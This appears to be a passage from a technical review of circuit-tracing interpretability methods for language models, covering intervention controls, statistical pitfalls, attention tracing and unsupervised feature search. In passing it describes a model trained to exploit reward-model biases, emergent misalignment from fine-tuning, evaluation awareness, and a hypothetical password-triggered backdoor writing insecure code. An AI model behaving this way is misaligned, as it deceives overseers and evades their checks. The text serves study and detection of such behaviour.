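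The changes are also large. Some of the swaps in the Dallas experiment needed features at eight times their original strength, and suppressing a feature usually means giving it a negative value, which never happens in an ordinary run. Changes this large could alter the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. The researchers' explanation is that large changes are needed because their features capture only part of each mechanism. This is plausible, but it could also be used to excuse a weak result for a feature that plays no part. Reporting the effect at several strengths, starting within the normal range, helps because an effect that grows steadily from there is more convincing than one that appears suddenly at eightfold.

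Searching for the best layers can also inflate a feature's apparent effect. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. If a feature had no real role and its effects at 18 layers were independent random numbers with an average of zero, the largest would still be about 1.8 standard deviations above zero on average. A fair comparison would give random features the same search, as Birardi and Paulo did for the strength of their interventions.

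The way direct edges are constructed almost guarantees that they pass a test, so Ameisen and colleagues look instead at later features and at the word the model writes. The word is the better check because reading it doesn't involve the transcoder. If the answer changes from "Austin" to "Sacramento", the original model's output has changed, whereas a fall in a later "say Austin" feature is measured with the same dictionary that suggested the mechanism.

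The specificity of the change also matters. Almost any large disturbance will make a right answer less likely, so a drop in the probability of "Austin" is weak evidence. A switch to the capital of California is stronger evidence because very few disturbances would produce it. In the best interventions, researchers therefore state the new output in advance, which rules out explanations made up afterwards, such as the one that fitted 98 but not 91 in the addition experiments.

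### Labels that fit and are wrong

Ameisen and colleagues at first thought the addition feature for 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5, because a 5 came next in the passages they read where the feature was active.

An intervention on the original sum would not have revealed the error, because under either label, suppressing the feature in 36 + 59 should disturb the final 5, and it does. The labels imply different results for a sum such as 37 + 58, which also ends in 5 but should not activate a feature for 6 and 9. Steering can therefore confirm that a feature matters on a prompt even when its description is false. Telling which description is right requires testing new inputs, chosen because the rival descriptions imply different results for them.

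Among the same features, Ameisen and colleagues also found it hard to tell apart those that track a number's rough size at different scales. Some features seemed to respond to only a few inputs, but the researchers couldn't easily tell whether this was true or whether those inputs were just more common in their sample of text. They expect labels to be worse in areas such as refusals of harmful requests, where there may be dozens of similar features and nobody can list every case. They say their interpretations are usually much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active.

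Automatic scores don't establish whether the label on a particular box in a diagram is correct. Ameisen and colleagues used language models to rate how interpretable their features were, and the ratings rose with the size of the dictionary. A high average means only that many features have some describable pattern.

One safeguard is for researchers to try to work out what a feature represents before they read examples of text that activate it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) does this in what it calls blind case studies. Normally, a person reads the examples first, forms an idea, and then easily finds connections in the graph that fit it. In a blind study, researchers commit to an interpretation first, so they can use the unread examples to test it.

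Blinding is especially useful for unanticipated variables, since the most likely mistake is to give something strange a familiar name. Blinding can't supply a concept the interpreter lacks. But if several people label a feature independently and none of their labels predicts where it will be active, that is a reason to leave it unnamed.

### From one prompt to others

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, explain that they turned to graphs for single prompts mainly to avoid the misleading fixed weights between features. Keeping only the largest weights wouldn't remove them. A 2026 note in Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, reports that weights that help or harm the model both occur at every size. A map of the strongest weights would therefore include some harmful ones and omit some helpful ones.

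A general account is still possible in a small enough area. Ameisen and colleagues examined the features of Claude 3.5 Haiku that are active on at least ten of the 10,000 two-digit sums, and found that most of the fixed connections between them made sense. For instance, features for numbers ending in 5 receive input from the feature for 6 and 9 and from those for 7 and 8. This is good evidence that the mechanism for 36 + 59 applies to two-digit addition in general.

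Findings from shorter numbers may not hold for longer ones. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each addend, from one to eight. For each subtask, he scored the connections between the attention heads and MLP layers of Gemma-2-2B by how much removing each one hurt performance. He then compared the rankings across subtasks using Spearman correlations.

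With a threshold of 0.6 for treating two circuits as equivalent, the subtasks fell into about five families. Problems with a longer first number were in a different family from problems with a longer second number, although swapping the numbers doesn't change the sum. The model's accuracy also differed between these problems, in some cases by more than 20%. At a threshold of 0.4 all the subtasks formed one family, and as the threshold approached 1 each subtask formed its own. So the circuits share important parts, but no two are identical, and the number of addition mechanisms the model has depends on the threshold chosen.

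Sun's circuits are made of large components, not dictionary features. A correlation below 1 may also reflect either a different mechanism or a different sample of problems, which would change the ranking somewhat even if the mechanism stayed the same. Splitting the problems from one subtask into two random halves and comparing their rankings would show how much of the difference is due to sampling.

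The same idea works for any set of prompts. A researcher can draw a new set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, run the search again, and do this 100 times. A head that appears in 98 of the runs deserves more confidence than one that appears in 40. Without such a check, readers can't tell from a circuit diagram how fragile the circuit is. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues for stricter statistics in the field, circuits vary with minor experimental choices and often fail to carry over to new data. Zhang and Wang also list changes in prompts and settings as a known source of instability, in addition to the gradient errors they measured themselves.

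Small samples can also miss many exceptions. If a mechanism appears in 10 out of 10 randomly chosen prompts, it could still be absent from up to 26% of all such prompts, at 95% confidence. With 20 out of 20, the limit is 14%. These limits assume random selection, but researchers tend to show the graphs they were able to read, and those are weak evidence of how often the mechanism occurs.

Results also vary with the dictionary, so a boundary between two features may come from the dictionary rather than the model. Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, and a different seed could divide the same activations into different features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats variation between seeds as an ordinary source of error that researchers should measure. Ameisen and colleagues' published comparisons are between dictionaries of different sizes and types.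 Increasing the size alone made their features for writing a particular word more specialised.

A fair test would be to train several dictionaries that differ only in their seed and check whether each contains something that plays the same role, even if the features don't match one for one. Training each dictionary takes hundreds or thousands of processor hours. Tracing the same prompt through the model's own neurons is a test that takes far less compute, and the Dallas result has already passed it.

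### Explanations for networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested a very large number of locations without correcting for those that would pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on BERT, an older language model, with random weights instead of trained ones.

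The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this untrained network and looked in its activations for signs of whether each review was positive. Several components correlated with the answer at the usual threshold of significance. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple tests, and they don't expect these correlations to survive a correction. A probe also predicted the answer better than chance, which is harder to dismiss. But a random network still turns "awful" and "wonderful" into different vectors, so a probe can pick up information that was already in the words, even though the network has computed nothing useful with it.

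The right baseline for a probe is therefore its score on a randomised copy of the network, which can be well above 50%. In the paper's tests, this comparison eliminated some false findings and made others much smaller. Other methods are also at risk. The paper cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful features in random transformers, and other work in which circuit searches produced explanations of random networks. Being able to interpret a feature therefore isn't enough to show that the model learned it.

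Starting from a behaviour gives some protection, because a network with random weights doesn't answer "Austin" and so leaves nothing to trace. Attribution graphs therefore need subtler controls than a fully randomised network. The paper suggests randomising only one block, or using a copy of the model from partway through training. If a copy that can't yet do the task yields the same features and an equally persuasive diagram, those features don't explain how the finished model does it. As a control on the human part of the procedure, a researcher could shuffle the feature descriptions in a graph and see whether a colleague still finds a coherent story in it.

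Even with a perfect control, several different explanations can fit the same evidence, which the paper regards as a deeper problem than false positives. Suppose the output is the larger of two signals, A and B, and both equal 1. A circuit that contains only A reproduces the output, and so does one that contains only B. Removing either signal alone has no effect. Two careful teams could publish different circuits that both pass the usual tests. Removing A and B together would reveal the redundancy, but only if somebody thinks of trying it. More data from the same experiment wouldn't help. The paper calls this problem overdetermination and recommends a wider range of interventions.

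### Checks for a single finding

Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to use a founding year to date volumes of the journal *Polymer*. Nobody has yet reported a direct intervention on that variable, so it is a good case to try all this on.

A convincing experiment would begin with a written prediction. For volume 16 of *Polymer*, the model should give 1975. If a researcher replaces the founding-year features with those for journals that began in 1963 and also publish one volume a year, the answer should change to 1978. The researcher would choose the strength and layers of the intervention using one set of references, then keep them fixed for another, so that the search for a good setting doesn't inflate the result.

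Two controls would show whether the change is specific. Swapping in the same number of random features, with an equally wide search over settings, should almost never produce 1978. Swapping in features for a journal that also began in 1960 but covers another field should leave the date at 1975. If this swap moves the date, the features encode something other than the founding year.

To test the label, the researcher could show someone who doesn't know the hypothesis a list of journals with the features' activity on each, and ask what the journals with active features have in common. They might answer "chemistry journals", which would be wrong even though it fits *Polymer* just as well. To test how general the mechanism is, the researcher would draw perhaps 50 references at random from journals with one volume a year and report all of them, including those where no founding-year feature turns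 up.

Finally, the researcher would look for the same variable with a second dictionary or in the model's neurons. If the variable is missing there even though the swap works as predicted, the model can evidently use such a signal when someone supplies it, but it would still be unclear whether the model normally represents founding years this way.

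## Which variables does backward tracing miss?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is an informal judgement of their own method, and they say it is hard to quantify precisely. It doesn't come from testing a random sample of prompts against a fixed standard of success, so another team with other prompts might get a very different figure.

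The estimate counts prompts, so it also doesn't measure coverage, the share of a model's variables that a method can find. A prompt can count as a success even if the graph reveals one variable and misses fifty. Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Some of the gaps come from how researchers build the graphs, and better tools could close them, while others come from starting with a single output.

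### Why attention moved the information

Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features on the first "Sally" to features that promote the same word at the end. These edges show that the name came from earlier in the text, but not why the model picked that word over all the others. The likely reason is that an induction head attends to "Sally" because it came after the first "Aunt".

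The graph leaves this out because it holds attention fixed. Path patching can show it, since a researcher can choose a head's query or key as the receiver, as Wang and colleagues did for the name movers. Ameisen and colleagues concede that, on this example, their method could be seen as a step backward.

The gap matters more in a multiple-choice question. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when World War II ended and offered 1776 as option A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. The model answered B, and in the graph this answer traced back to a feature active on tokens following "(B)". The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers then searched by hand and found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features play a crucial role.

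The graph for the answer didn't show "correct answer", the most important variable in this computation. The omission was easy to notice here because the model obviously has to pick out the right year somehow. On a less familiar task, a reader might mistake a similar graph for a complete explanation.

### Adding attention to the graph

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a repair that explains the scores a head converts into attention weights. Each score depends on the residual-stream vector $x_q$ at the position that is attending and the vector $x_k$ at the position it might attend to. If a sparse autoencoder has broken both vectors into features, the score breaks up too:

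$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j \left(v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Because the matrix $W_{QK}$ is fixed for each head, the head's attention score can be split into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the other position. Each contribution depends on the two features' activations and directions. With 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 pairs, so the researchers list the largest contributions first.

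Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which attention heads carried each edge. In a transcoder graph, an edge can pass through a chain of heads in successive layers. If each layer has 12 heads and a path can go through one of them or skip the layer, there are 13¹⁰ possible chains across ten layers, or about 138 billion. They avoided these chains by using sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. But this method loses the linear steps through the MLP layers that transcoders provide, so an edge may hold only very close to the prompt being studied.

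On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that copied the name responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from what these heads read at "Sally", the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to the option with the "correct answer" features. The researchers tested this by suppressing those features on the right option and adding them to a wrong one.

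The method also revealed a mechanism that the researchers hadn't expected. Asked whether a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes", and asked whether it is red, it answers "No". One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another set does so when they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the input to these heads was enough to change the answer to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had assumed that the model would first work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. In an ordinary graph, both answers would trace back to rather similar features on "banana", because the main difference lies in which heads carry the information.

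The repair is still incomplete because it explains a head's scores but not how positions compete, which also affects the weights. People have to look for important competitors by hand. Kamath and colleagues also left the effect of word order on induction for later work. They report case studies rather than a new success rate, so it is unclear how much attention tracing would raise the estimated success rate of one quarter.

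Other researchers have tried replacing the attention layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, which breaks attention into sparse units that serve the same role as transcoder features. Lorsa and transcoders together recovered the induction mechanism in a two-layer model, but that model was too limited to show much else. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since built such replacements for Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* displays the resulting graphs, which list the pairs of features that led each attention unit to attend where it did.

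*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains the model further until most of its attention links have no effect. Across ten graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attention behind an average edge. But the simpler graph describes the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

Tracing effects on attention is not yet standard practice. Draye and colleagues list frozen attention as a limitation of their 2026 library, and Hanna and Ameisen's graphs of planning also leave out these effects.

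### Trails that end in an error node

Even with attention included, Kamath and colleagues could not fully explain where the "correct answer" features came from. These features seemed to depend on features for 1945 as the year the war ended and on features for the question's reference to the end of the war. But error nodes hid the links between the words, and a trace cannot continue past an error node.

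Error nodes sometimes hide nearly all of the intermediate variables. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a macro that searches for passwords, using scrambled spelling and erratic capitals, and the model refused. In the graph, features related to refusal were active just before the reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful. This didn't surprise them, because the transcoder was trained on little text of this kind. People trying to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text, so the method is likely to do badly on some of the prompts that safety researchers most want to understand.

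Recent dictionaries still leave large errors on ordinary text. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. Their method activates exactly 360 features per token, and the number in each layer can vary. On 100 prompts, its scores averaged 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement, compared with 0.894 and 0.577 when every layer got the same number of features. A replacement score of 0.617 means that about 38% of the influence on the output still came from error nodes.

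The best transcoder failed to reproduce 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs. The error was much higher than average in the middle layers. With equal numbers of features, the unexplained share in layers 15 to 19 was above 40%, and the new method lowered it by less than two percentage points. This is unfortunate because the more abstract features tend to be in the middle of a graph.

Larger dictionaries help, but only gradually. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features cut the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features, but they tested only a fourfold range of dictionary sizes.

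A dictionary can explain 73% of the variance without finding 73% of the variables. A concept that comes up once in a million tokens adds almost nothing to the average error, so the dictionary can leave it out and still score well. The 100 test prompts also came from the same mixture of text as the training data, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the dictionary handles inputs as strange as the scrambled request.

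### Features that were switched off

Attribution graphs normally include only active features, but a model's answer can also depend on a feature being inactive. When Claude 3.5 Haiku replies to a user, features for the assistant's role directly promote "can't answer" features. Lindsey and colleagues take this to mean that the model assumes by default that it doesn't know the answer. Features for familiar names and for questions with known answers suppress the "can't answer" features. This suppression lets the model say "basketball" when someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays. The graph for "basketball" doesn't show the "can't answer" features because they are inactive.

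The researchers found the features for known and unknown answers by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about "Michael Batkin", a name they made up. They looked for features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. Changing these features could make the model behave as though it knew something it didn't, or didn't know something it did.

This mechanism may also explain some invented answers. In one case, the model named a paper by a real author whose work it hadn't learned enough about. Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence that it had recognised the author's name and wrongly treated the question as answerable. To understand the mistake, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" features were off, which the ordinary graph can't show.

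Comparing prompts has the same problem as activation patching, because someone has to choose a contrast that reveals the missing variable. An invented name is a natural choice when the question is about what the model knows. If nobody suspects that a feature is being suppressed, there may be no obvious contrast. A researcher can add an inactive feature to the graph by hand, but must pick it from the tens of millions in the dictionary.

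Ameisen and colleagues suggest removing active features one at a time and recording which inactive features switch on. This wouldn't require guessing what is missing. But it would fail if two active features were each strong enough to keep a third one off, because removing only one of them would leave the third off.

Redundancy causes similar trouble for searches for the smallest circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) points out that these searches keep one of two equivalent paths and discard the other. Testing combinations of components could reveal both, but 1,000 components make about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. An attribution graph includes both paths as long as their features are active and in the dictionary.

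### One variable split into many features

In one example of feature splitting, Ameisen and colleagues' twelve "during" prompts had no active feature in common. The dictionary had several narrow features for saying "during" instead of one general one.

Splitting can make one mechanism look like several. If the model uses the same "say during" variable on two prompts, their graphs may contain different fragments of it and so share no node for it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the amount of generalisation they find across prompts as a lower bound.

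Feature splitting can also remove a variable from a pruned graph. Suppose a variable has 10% of the total influence on an output. As a single feature, it would rank near the top and survive pruning. If the dictionary splits it into 20 features with 0.5% each, all of them may fall below the cut-off.

In a related problem called feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities other than New York and Los Angeles. A graph for a prompt about New York would contain the New York feature but not the US cities feature, even if the model represents New York as a US city and uses that fact.

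A smaller dictionary has more general features, but it leaves more of the computation in error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues think the solution will probably be a dictionary with features at several levels of generality. The Matryoshka sparse autoencoder is one such proposal. For now, researchers mostly group the fragments into supernodes afterwards, by hand or with automatic methods such as Birardi and Paulo's. Grouping takes work and can't recover fragments that never entered the graph.

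### One token on one prompt

Even with perfect dictionaries and complete attention tracing, backward tracing would still miss any variable that the model doesn't use on the chosen prompt. The graph for a prompt about the capital of Texas couldn't have shown that the model uses a journal's founding year to complete citations. Researchers found that variable only after they switched to a different prompt.

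The same limit applies to behaviour nobody has seen. For example, a model might write insecure code only when the prompt contains a certain password. Until someone enters the password, there is no insecure code to trace back from, and the features that recognise the password may never be active. Someone has to discover the behaviour by other means before backward tracing can explain it.

Long answers are difficult to trace even when researchers have seen the behaviour, because each graph starts from one position in the text. Reading a graph takes about two hours, so reading one for every token of a 500-token answer would take 1,000 hours, and a researcher has to choose a few tokens.

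Sometimes there is a good place to start tracing. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. After listing some law schools, this model abruptly reminded the user to call 9-1-1 if they witnessed a crime. The researchers traced back from the first word after the blank line where the subject changed. They found that features for the reward-model biases helped promote openings such as "remember" and "by the way".

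The researchers generated 50 continuations from that point, of which 42% mentioned calling 9-1-1 and 56% encouraged the user to vote. Suppressing the bias features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%. One word was enough here because the digression had a clear beginning. The researchers also knew which biases the model had learned in training, which made the features easier to interpret.

If an answer is slightly too flattering throughout, there is no single word from which to trace the flattery back. Flattery might make each word only a little more likely, and the graph for any one word would mostly show the grammar and the topic. A researcher could add up the logits of all the words and trace back from the total, but grammar and topic would probably dominate that graph too.

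### Starting from a direction

A trace can also start from a direction in the model's activations that represents an action or a concept. This could help with refusals, which are hard to trace from their first word because they can begin with "I", "Sorry" or "No", and "I" also begins many helpful answers. Earlier researchers found a direction that affects whether a model refuses, and tracing back from it could show what led to the refusal. But Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such directions may represent harmful content in general rather than the act of refusing. In that case, the trace would show how the model recognised harm and could miss why it refused.

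Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, tested the approach with concepts. They trained a linear probe to detect a concept, such as toxic language, and used its direction $\theta$ to score the residual-stream vector $x$ at one layer:

$$S = \theta^\top x$$

They then traced back from $S$ instead of a logit. Like $S$, a logit is the product of a fixed vector and the residual stream, so the rest of the calculation stays much the same. In one of their examples, a harassment report quotes a toxic message and the model predicts that the platform "removed" it. The graph for "removed" may not show how the model recognised the message as toxic, but a graph for the toxicity score is meant to show this.

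For each prompt, the researchers built one graph from the concept and one from the next token. They then removed the features that appeared in only one of the two graphs and measured the concept score and how often the most likely next token changed:

| Model and concept | Original score | Score without concept-only features | Token changed | Score without token-only features | Token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
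| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% | 101.8 | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 | 0% | 0.43 | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0% | 0.09 | 100% |

The scores are on different scales, so only changes within a row are meaningful. For toxicity, tracing from the concept clearly finds features that affect the score and that tracing from the next token misses. For truthfulness in Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features found only by tracing from the concept did not change the score.

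Palit and colleagues conclude that models represent a concept and choose the next token through separable mechanisms. But removing the features that appear in both graphs affected both the concept score and the next token, which complicates this conclusion. In Gemma-2-2B, removing them lowered the toxicity score to 36.5, slightly further than removing the concept-only features did, and changed the next token 38% of the time. For truthfulness, removing them lowered the score to 2.9 and changed the next token 67% of the time.

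The drop in the concept score after removing the concept-only features is expected, because the researchers selected those features for contributing to the score. If the next token stays the same, the model may hold the information without using it, in which case the concept isn't an intermediate variable. But the researchers tested only the next token, so the model could still use the concept later in the text.

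The package page for the open-source library circuit-tracer, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, now lists a custom target next to the usual logit target, which suggests that other researchers can trace from directions too. They still have to choose the direction first, and training a probe to find it takes labelled examples. A trace from toxicity might reveal an unexpected feature that contributes to the toxicity score, but a variable that has nothing to do with toxicity won't appear in the graph.

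## How does it compare with searching without a target behaviour?

Unsupervised search starts from the activations, so it can find variables that no trace would reach. But it doesn't show how the model uses them.

### Ranking, clustering and comparing

Most searches use a dictionary learned from a large body of text. Nobody can read all of its features, so researchers rank them and read the top of the list. *How to train your model organism* (2026), for example, tests auditing tools on clinical models with a planted bias. One tool lists the most strongly active features, with labels based on clinical text. Activation strength is easy to measure but a crude guide to importance, because a feature for the layout of a medical note could easily be more active than one for the patient's race.

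Clustering doesn't need a dictionary. A researcher saves the activation vector for each of, say, 100,000 passages, groups the vectors that lie close together, and reads a few passages from each group to see what they share. The passages often share only a topic or format. The method is also coarse because it usually puts each vector in one group, even though the vector may contain dozens of active features.

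Comparing a model before and after training narrows the search to whatever the training changed. Researchers run the same text through both versions and rank features by how much their activations rose or fell. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes such a search, using a dictionary of 2 million features from a middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. Fine-tuning on bad advice had made a model misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers had already found several features for misaligned personas among those that rose most, and these helped to cause the bad behaviour. They then found several features for helpful-assistant personas among those that fell most, and linked them causally to good behaviour. An attribution graph for a harmful answer could easily leave out these helpful-assistant features, because it normally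 includes only active features.

### A variable with no behaviour attached

The best argument for unsupervised search is that it can find a variable that doesn't affect the model's answers to any of the tested prompts. Suppose a model represents whether the user seems to be a journalist, but this affects only its answers about the company that made it. An auditor who tests it on maths and coding will never see "journalist" in a graph. A search through the features active in ordinary conversations might find it.

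Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a search without a target behaviour. Researchers inspected the features that had changed most between several checkpoints late in training. Some changes were what the training should have produced, such as more activity in features for factual accuracy on tests of honesty. But a feature for spiritual and metaphysical content had also become significantly more active across a broad range of test transcripts. In separate behavioural tests, Opus 4.6 showed less spiritual behaviour than its predecessor, so someone who started from the outputs would have had little reason to look for this feature. Anthropic doesn't connect the finding to anything the model does.

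The same analysis had been more useful on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it revealed a large increase in evaluation awareness, the model's internal representation that someone is testing it. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

*Position* (2025) defends sparse autoencoders as a way to find unknown concepts. They have often done worse than simpler methods, but the paper argues that those results come from tasks in which the researcher already knows the concept and wants to act on it.

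The search still depends on the text the researcher uses. A secret password that never occurs in the dictionary's training text will probably have no feature of its own, and even if a feature exists, the researcher won't see it activate without a passage that triggers it.

### A claim that someone can test

The advantage of tracing is that every candidate comes with a causal claim. A node in an attribution graph implies that, on a given prompt, a feature raised or lowered the score of a particular word through particular later features. A researcher can test this by suppressing the feature. The claim may be false, since it describes the replacement model, but unlike an entry in a ranked list, it specifies which experiment to run and what result to expect.

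Another investigation of Opus 4.6 shows the difference. Early versions sometimes replied in another language to messages written in English. One user wrote that their mother was sleeping in the next room while they sat up drinking vodka at 3 a.m., and the model answered in Russian. A feature for Russia activated at the word "next", before the message mentioned vodka. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words, on this and four other transcripts, each with a different language. In all five, Opus 4.6 represented the user's supposed language long before it replied.

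This timing fits the explanation that the model had guessed the user's native language and answered in it. But Anthropic doesn't report suppressing the Russia feature to see whether the model would then reply in English. A trace from the first Russian word would have predicted how much effect suppressing the feature should have.

### From 30 million features to a few hundred

Ameisen and colleagues trained a 30-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an average of 235 features active per token. A ten-token prompt therefore has about 2,350 candidate nodes, and pruning typically leaves about a tenth of them, or about 235 nodes.

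Suppose a researcher has a hypothesis and that one irrelevant feature in 1,000 looks as though it fits. The number of these chance matches depends on how many features the researcher considers:

| Candidates | Number | Chance matches | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dictionary | 30 million | 30,000 | 57 years without a break |
| Active on a ten-token prompt | 2,350 | 2.35 | 39 hours |
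| Left after pruning | 235 | 0.24 | 4 hours |

With 30,000 chance matches, a person can find apparent support for almost any hypothesis. With two or three, they can test each one.

The gap is smaller if a computer does the scoring. Suppose the scores of irrelevant features follow a normal distribution and the researcher accepts a 5% risk of any false match. A genuine match must then stand out by about 5.9 standard deviations among 30 million candidates and by 4.1 among 2,350. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so the larger search needs only about twice as many examples. People reading passages can't close the gap this way. For the same 5% risk, their chance of misjudging an irrelevant feature would have to be about one in 600 million for the whole dictionary and one in 47,000 for the short prompt.

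However, most of the reduction comes from listing only the features active on the same ten tokens, which gives the same 2,350 candidates without any tracing. Restricting the search to a narrow subject has a similar effect. Ameisen and colleagues counted 2,931 features that were prominent on two-digit addition in their 18-layer model. Tracing cuts the 2,350 to about 235 and ranks them by their influence on the output. Ranking by activation strength instead might put a feature for the start of a sentence above the one that determined the answer.

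The estimate of chance matches is also too low for a graph, because most active features relate to the prompt and so aren't a random sample of the dictionary. On a prompt about Dallas, many features will concern Texas, cities or government, so far more than one in 1,000 will seem to support a hypothesis about Texas. The number of candidates also grows with the amount of text. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 235,000 candidate nodes, and so do 100 prompts of ten tokens each, taken together. Someone who builds 100 graphs and reports the most striking variable has searched the candidates in all 100.

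### One dictionary behind both methods

The two strategies differ only partly, because an attribution graph takes its nodes from a dictionary that was itself learned without a target behaviour. If the dictionary lacks a concept, that concept does not appear in a ranked list of features, and it appears in a graph only as part of an error node. If the dictionary has split the concept into twenty fragments, both methods return fragments. The 30-million-feature dictionary had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, so a good deal could be missing.

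Agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems. If a search and a trace both return a "journalist" feature from the same dictionary, their agreement is evidence that the feature matters, but it doesn't independently confirm that the model has such a variable.

Patching copies whole activations, including whatever a dictionary would have missed. Graphs built from the model's own neurons also avoid this problem. But patching finds a location without identifying what is represented there, and most neurons respond to several unrelated things.

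Despite these drawbacks, patching is worth doing as a check on the dictionary. In the scrambled request for a password-stealing macro, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Patching the residual stream at each of those words in turn could show where the model detects that the request is harmful. If patching at a word changes the refusal but changing the known features there doesn't, the dictionary is missing something that the model uses.

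### Two shortlists from the same dictionary

The most direct comparison is in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), an OpenAI study prompted by a weakness in the company's earlier work on emergent misalignment. In that work, the researchers ranked features by how much their activations changed during fine-tuning. They then steered the model with only the top-ranked features to see which affected its behaviour, because steering with every feature would have taken too much computation. But the features that change most aren't necessarily the ones that cause the bad behaviour, so the researchers might not have tested the real causes.

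The new method ranks features by their estimated effect on a completion. Let $a_t$ be the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar a$ the average activation over many other prompts, and $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$. The loss is lower the more probable the model finds the completion, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $a_t$. The score is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -\left(g_t \cdot d_i\right)\left((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\right)$$

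This is attribution patching with the average activation in place of a contrasting prompt. Suppose that along the feature's direction, the activation is 3 units above average and the loss on a harmful completion falls by 0.2 per unit. The score is 0.6, so returning the activation to its average would raise the loss by about 0.6.

The researchers then do the same for a harmless completion of the same prompt. If the loss on the harmless completion falls by only 0.05 per unit, the score is 0.15 and the difference is 0.45. The prompt's activations are the same in both cases, so only the slopes differ. A very active feature that lowers the loss on both completions equally gets a difference of zero, which removes features that merely reflect the topic. The researchers average the differences over all the prompt's tokens and over many pairs of completions.

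The researchers made this comparison on two misaligned models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and misbehaved more broadly as a result. The other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. For each model, they took the 100 features with the largest attribution differences and the 100 with the largest activation differences from a separate, well-behaved model. They suppressed each feature in the misaligned model, boosted it in the well-behaved one, and had GPT-5 grade the results. They used 35 pairs of completions for the health model and 148 for the other.

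In both cases and both directions, the attribution list contained more features that changed the behaviour, and the average effect was larger. Dupre la Tour and Mossing plot the effects but do not give totals in the text, so it is hard to say how large the advantage is.

They don't find the result surprising, because attribution selects features for their causal effect, which steering then measures. The comparison is still useful because researchers can steer with only a limited number of features, and a better shortlist helps them miss fewer causes. A list of the largest changes will also contain some noise. If fine-tuning had changed nothing and all 2 million differences were random, the top 100 would still be at least 3.9 standard deviations above the average.

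Making a shortlist by attribution requires examples of the misbehaviour, so someone must already have seen it and sorted the completions into good and bad, whereas making one by comparing activations requires two versions of the model but no knowledge of what went wrong.

Attribution can also miss a change that affects every prompt. The formula can give a positive score to a feature that is less active than average, if that feature would have made the harmful completion less likely. But if fine-tuning has weakened a helpful-assistant feature on every prompt, its average has fallen too, and the feature may be only slightly below it. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original would reveal the drop.

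### A feature with two descriptions

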